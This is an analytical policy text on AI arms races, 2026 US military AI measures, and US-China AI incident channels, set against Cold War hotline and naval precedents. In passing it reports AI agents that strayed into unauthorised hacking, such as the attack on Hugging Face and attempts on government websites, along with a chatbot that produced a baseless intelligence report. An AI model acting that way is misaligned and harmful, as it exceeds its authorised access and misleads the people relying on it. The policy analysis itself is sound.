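Rendall and colleagues argue that a developer can build advanced AI faster if it ignores safety. A race would leave less time for safety research, draw money and staff away from it and make rivals less willing to share what they learn. Supporters of racing reply that a country with a comfortable lead could afford to slow down and make its systems safe. They add that researchers may need advanced models to learn how to control them. The two sides disagree partly about whether the leader would use its lead this way. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the Trump administration would, since it has shown little concern about controlling such systems.

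In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) present the case for racing as a game between two states, then criticise it. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches the most competent people at every mental task. If both states hold back, each gets 3 points, and if both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each state therefore scores higher by racing, whatever the other does.

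That reasoning assumes the rival's choice is fixed, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that one state's racing makes the other more likely to race. In the extreme case where racing guarantees that the rival races too, racing earns 2 points. Holding back earns an average of 3 × (1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance that the rival would race anyway, so holding back is better when *p* is below one-third. The payoffs only rank the outcomes, so the exact threshold means little, but the example shows how incidents could affect the choice.

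In the earlier calculation, one incident raised a government's belief that its rival was hostile from 20 to 33 per cent, and a second raised it to 50. Suppose the government assumes that a hostile rival will race whatever happens, while a peaceful one will race only if provoked. The value of restraint then falls from 2.4 points to 2 after the first incident and to 1.5 after the second. The second incident therefore makes racing look better, even if the rival's plans have not changed.

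The evidence that deadlines lead armed forces to skip tests is stronger than the evidence that foreign rivalry does. Four crashes during the development of the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft that takes off like a helicopter, killed 30 service members. Scharre reports that schedule pressure led the programme to carry out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow problem, which later caused a crash that killed 19 people. The programme manager blamed a funding deadline, not competition with another country. Rivalry could produce the same pressure if it led politicians to set tighter deadlines.

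A slow bureaucracy can still start building weapons before testing them. The F-35 fighter took about 25 years to go from idea to first deployment, yet the Pentagon began production before the first test flight. Kempkey and colleagues think the risk in wartime depends on how much safety measures reduce speed and performance, and on how far commanders value reliable weapons over quick ones. Armed forces have a strong interest in weapons they can control, so competition will not always lower safety standards.

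### American measures in 2026

The US government changed its military AI programmes a great deal in 2026. Officials tied few of those changes to an AI incident.

| Date | Measure | Connection with an AI incident |
|---|---|---|
| June | Order to speed up military use of AI | Came before the Hugging Face break-in |
| 31 August | Pentagon rules for AI-written software | Addresses a similar risk, but officials named no incident |
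| 29 September | Voluntary accord with six companies | Covers unintended hacking by AI |
| 30 September | Plan for an Autonomous Warfare Command | Officials cited changes in warfare |
| 4 October | Super Intelligence Force | Will review how the government learns of AI breaches |
| 19 October | New approach to buying autonomous systems | Officials cited performance in combat |

The US decisions to speed up military adoption of AI came before the summer's incidents with stray agents, so those incidents could not have influenced them. *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* (Weaver, 2026) reported on 8 June that the president had told the armed forces and national security agencies to adopt AI faster. Two months earlier, Pentagon leaders had ordered that Maven, the targeting and data system, become a permanent programme. The GTG-1002 espionage campaign and the alarm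 over Mythos came before these decisions and could have influenced them.

The Pentagon's software rules both set safeguards for AI-assisted development and promote AI as a way to deliver software faster. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, developers must treat AI-written code as unverified, and a person must approve any AI-made change that affects security or safety. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, approved the rules five days after OpenAI, METR and Redwood published their reports on the Hugging Face attack. Staff had probably drafted them earlier, since that is very little time to write rules for a whole department.

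The accord of 29 September has the clearest connection to the incidents. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* reports that the companies promised to keep their AI from hacking or accessing systems "in unintended ways". This closely matches what the stray agents had done. But the accord applies to companies, so it does not require the armed forces to test anything. Trump had dismissed the concerns behind it.

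On 30 September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star officer. The Straits Times quotes him as saying that "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it", and reports that he also cited the spread of cheap, precise weapons. His stated reasons did not include OpenAI's disclosure, five days earlier, of its models' possible attempts on US government websites, although the timing could suggest a link.

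A similar command had also been proposed earlier, in the Senate Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence bill, according to The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. Hegseth assigned planning for the new command to an existing Pentagon office for uncrewed systems, under the name Project Agincourt. The next day, the army issued its own instructions to speed up work on autonomous combat vehicles, supply boats and reconnaissance systems, aiming to field them by the 2028 budget year.

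Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes a memo of 30 November that calls for the Pentagon to nominate a commander by 7 January 2027 and for the command to begin operating by 1 October. That is little time for such a large reorganisation, and schedule pressure can weaken testing, as it did with the V-22.

In a letter of 19 October, Project Agincourt's leaders said that competitions, exercises and combat would decide which systems the Pentagon buys in large numbers, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. Such tests would show whether a drone can hit its target and survive jamming, but they would reveal less about whether it might cross a border after a faulty update, unless somebody designed an exercise to check.

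### The Super Intelligence Force

The Super Intelligence Force is a task force with 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026), which relays Reuters reporting. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's new official term for all AI, and does not refer to the hypothetical systems that worry Rendall and colleagues. If the 120 days began with the announcement on 4 October, the report is due around 1 February 2027. The group will also examine how the government learns of AI breaches and hacks, and whether it could respond better under existing law.

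Trump said the main task of his "Super Intelligence Force" is to keep the United States ahead in AI. Its leader, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high". Trump said he had formed the group following the accord, but El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* points out that he had already announced plans for an AI task force in September. The group has no stated role in enforcing the companies' promises.

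The group also connects civilian incidents with military programmes. One of its members, Emil Michael, is the Pentagon's head of research and engineering and oversees its AI office, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*. He could use the review's findings to demand better testing of military AI, or to argue that the Pentagon needs stronger AI to defend itself.

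The Pentagon renamed that office the Super Intelligence Office in the autumn but said its programmes and contracts would continue unchanged, so the new name is not evidence of a new policy. The office did become less open, however. *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the office's website now names only two leaders and that spokespeople would not confirm who runs Maven. A rival trying to work out who was responsible for a malfunction in Maven would have less information than before.

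The Pentagon's main rules on autonomous weapons, in Directive 3000.09, date from 2023 and require that people be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues that officials and experts cannot agree on what counts as an autonomous weapon, so it is also unclear which systems the rules cover. No revision prompted by the summer's incidents seems to have become public by early December.

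Official explanations are imperfect evidence of motives. A government may not want to admit that an incident exposed a weakness, and it can classify changes to its cyber forces. It can also use an incident to justify something it already wanted. But when a plan existed before an incident, as many of these did, the incident can at most have sped up or expanded the plan.

### China's response

Much less is known about China, which does not publish its military AI spending. No Chinese military budget or directive has been publicly tied to the AI incidents of 2026. Beijing was already interested in military AI by 2019, when its defence white paper predicted a move towards "intelligent" warfare.

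Chinese planners probably have more reason to react to the Autonomous Warfare Command than to a break-in at an American company. The command is a public commitment to build large numbers of uncrewed weapons, and Project Agincourt's leaders have named the Pacific as one of the regions where commanders may choose their own mix of these weapons. If China responds by building more drones, the competition will have intensified without an AI incident causing it.

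The command could still change the effects of later incidents. A permanent headquarters with its own commander and career paths for robotics specialists would have reason to argue for matching each Chinese advance, which in Richardson's terms would raise *k*. The command could also make the armed forces more careful, because the Senate committee's version would have authority to run operational tests. But the officers running those tests would work for a command under pressure to get new weapons into service.

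## Hotlines, notification and incident agreements

A US military that buys large numbers of uncrewed weapons for the Pacific may one day have to explain a malfunction to China, and China's military may have to explain one to the United States. An incident agreement settles in advance how each side will deliver such explanations. It can be a treaty, a set of rules between two navies or an understanding about which official answers the phone. An agreement may not prevent the first malfunction, but it can make the explanation easier to believe when later incidents are also malfunctions.

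### How an agreement stops suspicion from building up

A prompt report from the state responsible for an incident is evidence about its intentions. In an earlier example, each unexplained incident doubled the odds that a rival was hostile, so four incidents raised a government's estimate of the chance of hostility from 20 to 80 per cent. If the rival reports each incident within a day, and a peaceful state is three times as likely to do that as a hostile one, each incident instead multiplies the odds by two-thirds (2 ÷ 3), and four incidents lower the estimate from 20 to about 5 per cent. If a peaceful state is only twice as likely to report, the estimate stays at 20 per cent however many incidents there are.

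Once reporting is normal, failing to report an incident becomes evidence of hostility. If a peaceful state reports 90 per cent of its incidents and a hostile one 30 per cent, the hostile state is seven times as likely to leave an incident unreported (70 ÷ 10). This assumes that the peaceful state knows about all its own incidents. If it detects only half of them and reports 90 per cent of those, it will leave 55 per cent unreported, and the hostile state will be only about 1.3 times as likely to leave an incident unreported (70 ÷ 55). Undetected incidents are a real problem for AI, since OpenAI took about a week to notice that hundreds of its agents had attacked Hugging Face.

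Regular meetings give officials a routine place to complain. A minister can refer a stray drone to next month's meeting instead of making a public accusation or saying nothing. According to Leng, a government that loses a public dispute bargains harder in the next one, but a closed meeting of specialists has no obvious loser. The meetings also build up a record, so after a fourth incident officials can check how the first three ended and whether the rival made the repairs it promised.

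### The 1963 hotline

During the Cuban missile crisis, a long message from Khrushchev took about 12 hours to reach Washington and be decoded. In June 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a direct link. They used a teleprinter rather than a telephone because written messages gave translators time and left less room for misunderstanding.

The hotline had its first serious test in June 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. On 8 June Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS Liberty, which Israel said it had mistaken for an Egyptian vessel. President Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that American carrier aircraft were flying to the ship to investigate. Without this message, Soviet forces in the Mediterranean could have seen the planes take off and concluded that the United States was joining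 the war.

The hotline did not oblige anyone to send a message, but a 1971 agreement required each government to notify the other immediately of an accidental or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of nuclear war. The duty also covered signs of interference with missile warning systems, if these could create such a risk. A stray AI agent in an American or Russian warning network could arguably qualify. However, China never joined the agreement. The agreement also did not prevent the quarrel over the false alarm of 1979, when Brezhnev had to raise the matter himself.

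### Rules for warships

In the 1960s American and Soviet warships and aircraft regularly harassed each other. In May 1967 the American destroyer Walker collided with Soviet warships on two consecutive days in the Sea of Japan. A year later a Soviet bomber crashed into the sea after flying low past an American aircraft carrier. In May 1972 the two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which contained a few practical rules:

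- Ships that are watching another ship must stay far enough away to avoid a collision.
- Crews must not simulate attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side's ships.
- They must not shine searchlights at the other ship's bridge or launch objects towards it.
- Ships must signal their intentions when they manoeuvre close together.
- Each side must normally give three to five days' warning of activities that could endanger ships or aircraft.

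Complaints went through naval attachés, the officers who represent a navy at an embassy, so the two navies could deal with each other directly. Naval officers also met every year to review how the rules were working. Officers on both sides had risked the same collisions, which gave them a shared interest that diplomats lacked.

According to commonly cited American figures, serious incidents fell from more than 100 a year in the late 1960s to about 40 a year in the early 1980s. The whole fall cannot be attributed to the agreement, because relations improved generally in the early 1970s and the figures depend on what the navy chose to call serious. More impressively, the annual meetings continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and the 1983 shooting-down of the Korean airliner.

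The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement could not stop a government that wanted a collision. In February 1988, two Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American warships in Black Sea waters that the Soviet Union claimed. Nobody died. The following year, the two governments published a shared interpretation of the rules for passing through each other's waters.

The United States and China have held regular talks on safety at sea since 1998, but these have been easier to interrupt. China suspended them in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and resumed them only in April 2024. Regular talks can help when tension is high only if both governments keep holding them despite their other disputes.

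### Chernobyl and the duty to notify

When a reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, the Soviet government did not warn its neighbours. Two days later, workers at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden set off radiation alarms and at first suspected a leak at their own plant. Moscow acknowledged the accident that evening. On 26 September, member states of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which took effect a month later. The drafters could start from voluntary guidelines that the agency had published the year before.

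The convention applies when an accident releases or may release radioactive material that could cross a border and affect safety in another state. The responsible state must immediately report what happened, when and where, to the countries at risk or to the agency. It must then supply further details as they become available, including the likely cause and how the release is expected to develop. Each state names a contact point available at all hours and can mark information as confidential. Reporting accidents with nuclear weapons is voluntary.

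The duty to report nuclear accidents is hard to enforce. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. Researchers traced its probable origin to the southern Urals in Russia, but Russia denied responsibility, and no government reported an accident. Neighbouring countries could at least measure the cloud, whereas an AI agent that copies files and leaves may give them nothing to detect. A duty to report AI incidents would therefore matter more than the nuclear one and be easier to evade.

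Agreements can also fail to cover a serious incident. India and Pakistan agreed in 2005 to notify each other before testing ballistic missiles. The BrahMos that landed in Pakistan in 2022 was a cruise missile and was launched by accident, and either fact alone put it outside the agreement.

### The call that Beijing declined

On 4 February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had drifted across the United States for several days. The United States said the balloon was spying, while China said it was a civilian weather balloon that had blown off course. Immediately after the shootdown, the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe. The two ministries had had a telephone link since 2008, but China declined the call and later said the United States had not created the right atmosphere for one.

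American officials later said that the balloon had not collected intelligence while crossing the United States and that winds had probably blown it off course. China had at least part of an innocent explanation and a working phone line, but it refused to talk. Accepting the call could have looked like accepting the shootdown. A hotline for AI incidents would face the same problem if the victim state retaliated before calling.

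### US-China talks on AI, 2023 to September 2026

Presidents Biden and Xi met in Woodside, California, in November 2023 and authorised talks on AI risks. The talks began in Geneva in May 2024 and went badly. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said Chinese officials naturally see an American proposal to limit any capability as a trap.

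In November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Little followed until May 2026, when the debut of Anthropic's Mythos revived the idea of an emergency channel. A senior American official said then that the channel's form was still undecided.

A more alarming case became public on 18 September. 虎嗅网's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese commentary, relays a CNN story about an intelligence analyst for American special operations forces who used an AI chatbot that spring, during the conflict with Iran. The chatbot produced a report that a Chinese cargo ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and troops had assembled to board the ship when a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. CNN cited four sources. The Pentagon declined to comment, and China's foreign ministry said it was not aware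 of the matter.

If the account is right, an AI error nearly led American forces to board a rival's ship. Officials had been discussing an incident channel since May, and neither government has linked it to the ship, although the commentary suggests that the episode led to the channel because negotiators met two days after CNN's report. A hotline might not have helped, because the Americans believed their own report and asking Beijing about the cargo would have warned the ship.

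On 20 September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York. China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The next day Bessent said they had agreed on an "incident line" and would next discuss protocols, so that both sides could agree on the main dangers. *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months* reports that he named uncontrollable agents and hackers working outside any government as dangers. He also said OpenAI's management was responsible for the Hugging Face attack. That statement helps other governments separate a company's failure from American policy.

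The channel survived other disputes that month. China sent its negotiators 12 days after American agencies accused Chinese companies of distilling American models, probably with Beijing's knowledge. According to 虎嗅网, the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, had said chip export controls were not on the agenda. Leaving them out removed the subject that had dominated the Geneva talks, but it left a major Chinese grievance unresolved.

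### Two texts and a spoken promise

The White House announced the results of the Washington summit in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). It says that the United States and China "established the U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and agreed on a communication channel for SI incidents, as Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. The Chinese foreign ministry's version, quoted by The Straits Times, refers instead to a "China-US AI Dialogue" and a channel "for AI incidents". Both versions say that the dialogue will cover risks and benefits and that the next exchange is due in November.

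The different names are unlikely to cause trouble, even though the White House says both leaders agreed to use "super intelligence". However, the American text does not define an incident, which might cause trouble. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that it was unclear what notice each side would give the other. Washington had proposed alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security. According to 虎嗅网, the two sides have not settled who decides whether an incident is serious enough, and China does not want one side to set the threshold alone.

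Bessent described the channel again on 10 November, calling it a direct way for the two governments to alert each other to serious incidents. He wanted the dialogue to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, and China threatened countermeasures. Trump and Xi still met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a breakthrough, as The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports.

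Bessent claimed a larger result the next day. He first said that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that both sides agreed "no major military operation" should start without a human (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The first version would cover a drone that returns fire at a border, but the second probably would not. China's state news agency, Xinhua, was more general, quoting Xi as saying that the two countries should ensure AI "remains under human control" (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)).

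No written statement from the summit includes the military promise, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Trump spoke of minimal safeguards and said he and Xi had not discussed definitions, as iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil* reports. Back in Washington, he announced "joint guardrails" but did not say what they would contain or when negotiations would start (KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026)). Because the promise exists only in one minister's interview, Beijing would have little to cite if an American system later violated it.

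The leaders' meeting was separate from the officials' AI dialogue. Both governments had confirmed the dialogue's next round for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026) from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. It is unclear whether officials held that round or what they agreed. The dialogue's public terms are therefore still those from September, which include no agreed definition, threshold or contact point.

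### What a working channel needs

Earlier arrangements answered questions that the AI channel has so far left open, at least in public.

| Arrangement | Who talks to whom | What triggers a message | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1963 hotline | National leaders | A leader's decision | None |
| 1972 sea agreement | The two navies | Incidents, and planned activities that endanger others | Normally three to five days before planned activities |
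| 1986 convention | National contact points and the IAEA | An accident that may spread significant radiation across a border | Immediately |
| 2026 AI channel | Not public | Not public | Not public |

**Domestic reporting.** A government can't tell other states about incidents that its companies haven't reported to it. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that the United States and China would first need rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. The American accord from September is voluntary, so a company might wait months to report an incident, as OpenAI did with Australia. The Chinese government could then learn of an intrusion from its own investigators before the American government knew about it.

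The threshold for notifying the other government has to exclude most incidents. According to 虎嗅网, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, recorded 306 cases of AI slipping out of control in July 2026, or about ten a day. Officials who received reports of them all would soon stop reading them. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. That would exclude an agent that quietly reads a defence ministry's files. To cover such cases, the two governments could also list a few systems, such as nuclear command and power grids, where any unauthorised entry would require notification, however little damage it did.

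The person who answers a hotline also has to understand the incident. Triolo suggests dedicated technical staff, perhaps at existing AI safety institutes. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, thinks an incident affecting nuclear command should quickly go to both leaders. Bessent leads for the United States, but according to 虎嗅网, China has not clearly said who will run its end of the hotline. Naming a contact on each side would help avoid a delay like the one after OpenAI's email to Australia.

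A time limit works best in two stages. Within a day of learning about an incident, the responsible government could say which system was involved, roughly what it did and whether it has stopped. It could send a fuller explanation some weeks later. The Chernobyl convention divides its reports in a similar way. The first deadline has to run from detection, since nobody can report an intrusion they have not noticed. A government could then falsely claim to have noticed late, but requiring companies to record when they first detected a problem would make that claim easier to check.

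Triolo thinks the channel's survival in tense periods will depend on how well it protects sensitive information. For logs, a partial solution is for the operator to compute a short code, called a cryptographic hash, from the complete file and send only that code on the first day. The code reveals almost nothing about the contents, but it will no longer match if anyone edits the logs before handing them over. This would remove one reason to distrust logs that arrive weeks later, though it would not show that they were complete or accurate when the operator computed the code.

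### Objections to an AI incident channel

A hotline message is harder to dismiss as cheap talk if it reports an incident before the victim has noticed anything. Such a report is a costly signal in Kydd's sense, and the victim can check its details against its own records. Sceptics would be right to dismiss a bare denial sent after the victim has complained.

Messages sent through the channel could also reveal intelligence. If Beijing complained about an American agent in one ministry but not about the same agent in another, Washington would learn which network China monitors poorly. A government that reports its own incident may also expose a weakness in its models. Limiting the first message to a few agreed facts reduces this risk but does not remove it. Both governments will probably leave some incidents unreported for this reason, so failure to report one will not prove bad faith.

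American officials have a broader worry about bargaining with China. The Los Angeles Times reports that Washington came to believe earlier agreements, including one on cybersecurity under President Obama, had put American companies at a disadvantage. Stan reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". A channel that only passes on news of accidents requires much less than those agreements did, because neither side has to stop building anything. But if it led to new rules for companies at home, some of the same opposition would return.

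The most serious objection is that a hostile state could use the channel as cover. It could attack, report a malfunction within the hour and point to the agreement as proof of good faith. If hostile states reported as readily as peaceful ones, a report would be no evidence of intent.

Few intelligence services would use this cover, though, because reporting their own intrusion would lose them the access they worked to gain. A saboteur who has already shut down a power station loses much less by apologising. A prompt report should therefore be stronger evidence of an accident after a quiet intrusion than after a destructive attack. Keeping a record of reports also makes the cover harder to reuse, because a government that has blamed the same fault three times must explain why it left the system running.

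Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, told a panel that the September summit may have achieved close to the most that current relations allow. He still thought dialogue could help both governments understand the risks. If he is right, a first exchange about past incidents would be worthwhile even if a full notification system took years.

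### Rules for autonomous weapons

A hotline is used after something has gone wrong. In a 2021 paper for the Center for a New American Security, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an international autonomous incidents agreement, modelled partly on the 1972 rules for warships. It would set rules in advance for how uncrewed ships and aircraft behave when they meet those of another state. They also suggested marking autonomous systems and declaring some areas off limits to them.

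Uncrewed vehicles have already caused disputes of this kind. In December 2016 the Chinese navy seized an American underwater drone in the South China Sea and returned it five days later. In the example of Northland and Southland, a rule that no drone may fire near the other side's coast without a person's approval would probably have paused the exchange after the jamming. There would still have been an intruder in the strait and anger at the coastal station, but no one would have fired before the ministers heard about it.

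Governments keep secret the exact conditions under which their weapons fire, and no inspector can confirm how a rival's software will behave in future. Agreements about visible behaviour avoid part of this problem, because a coastguard can measure how close a drone came without seeing its code, just as a captain in 1972 could see where a gun was pointing. But such an agreement would cover few of the AI incidents of 2025 and 2026, which happened on networks and mostly involved civilian systems.

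United Nations talks on autonomous weapons have a different aim. Governments have discussed these weapons in Geneva since 2014 under a convention that restricts certain conventional weapons. The current expert group's task was to prepare the elements of a possible agreement, with a review conference due in November 2026. The group works by consensus, so one state can block an agreement even if a large majority supports it. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly supported further talks by 166 votes to 3, with Russia, Belarus and North Korea against.

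The UN secretary-general had called for a binding treaty by 2026, but no new rules under the convention were in force when the year ended. Even a protocol agreed at the review conference could not have taken effect by then, because a new protocol takes effect only six months after 20 states have accepted it. The Geneva talks have concentrated on how much human control the laws of war require when a weapon attacks. A treaty on human control might make some weapons less likely to fire at the wrong target, but governments would still need a separate arrangement for reporting a drone that strays across a border in peacetime.
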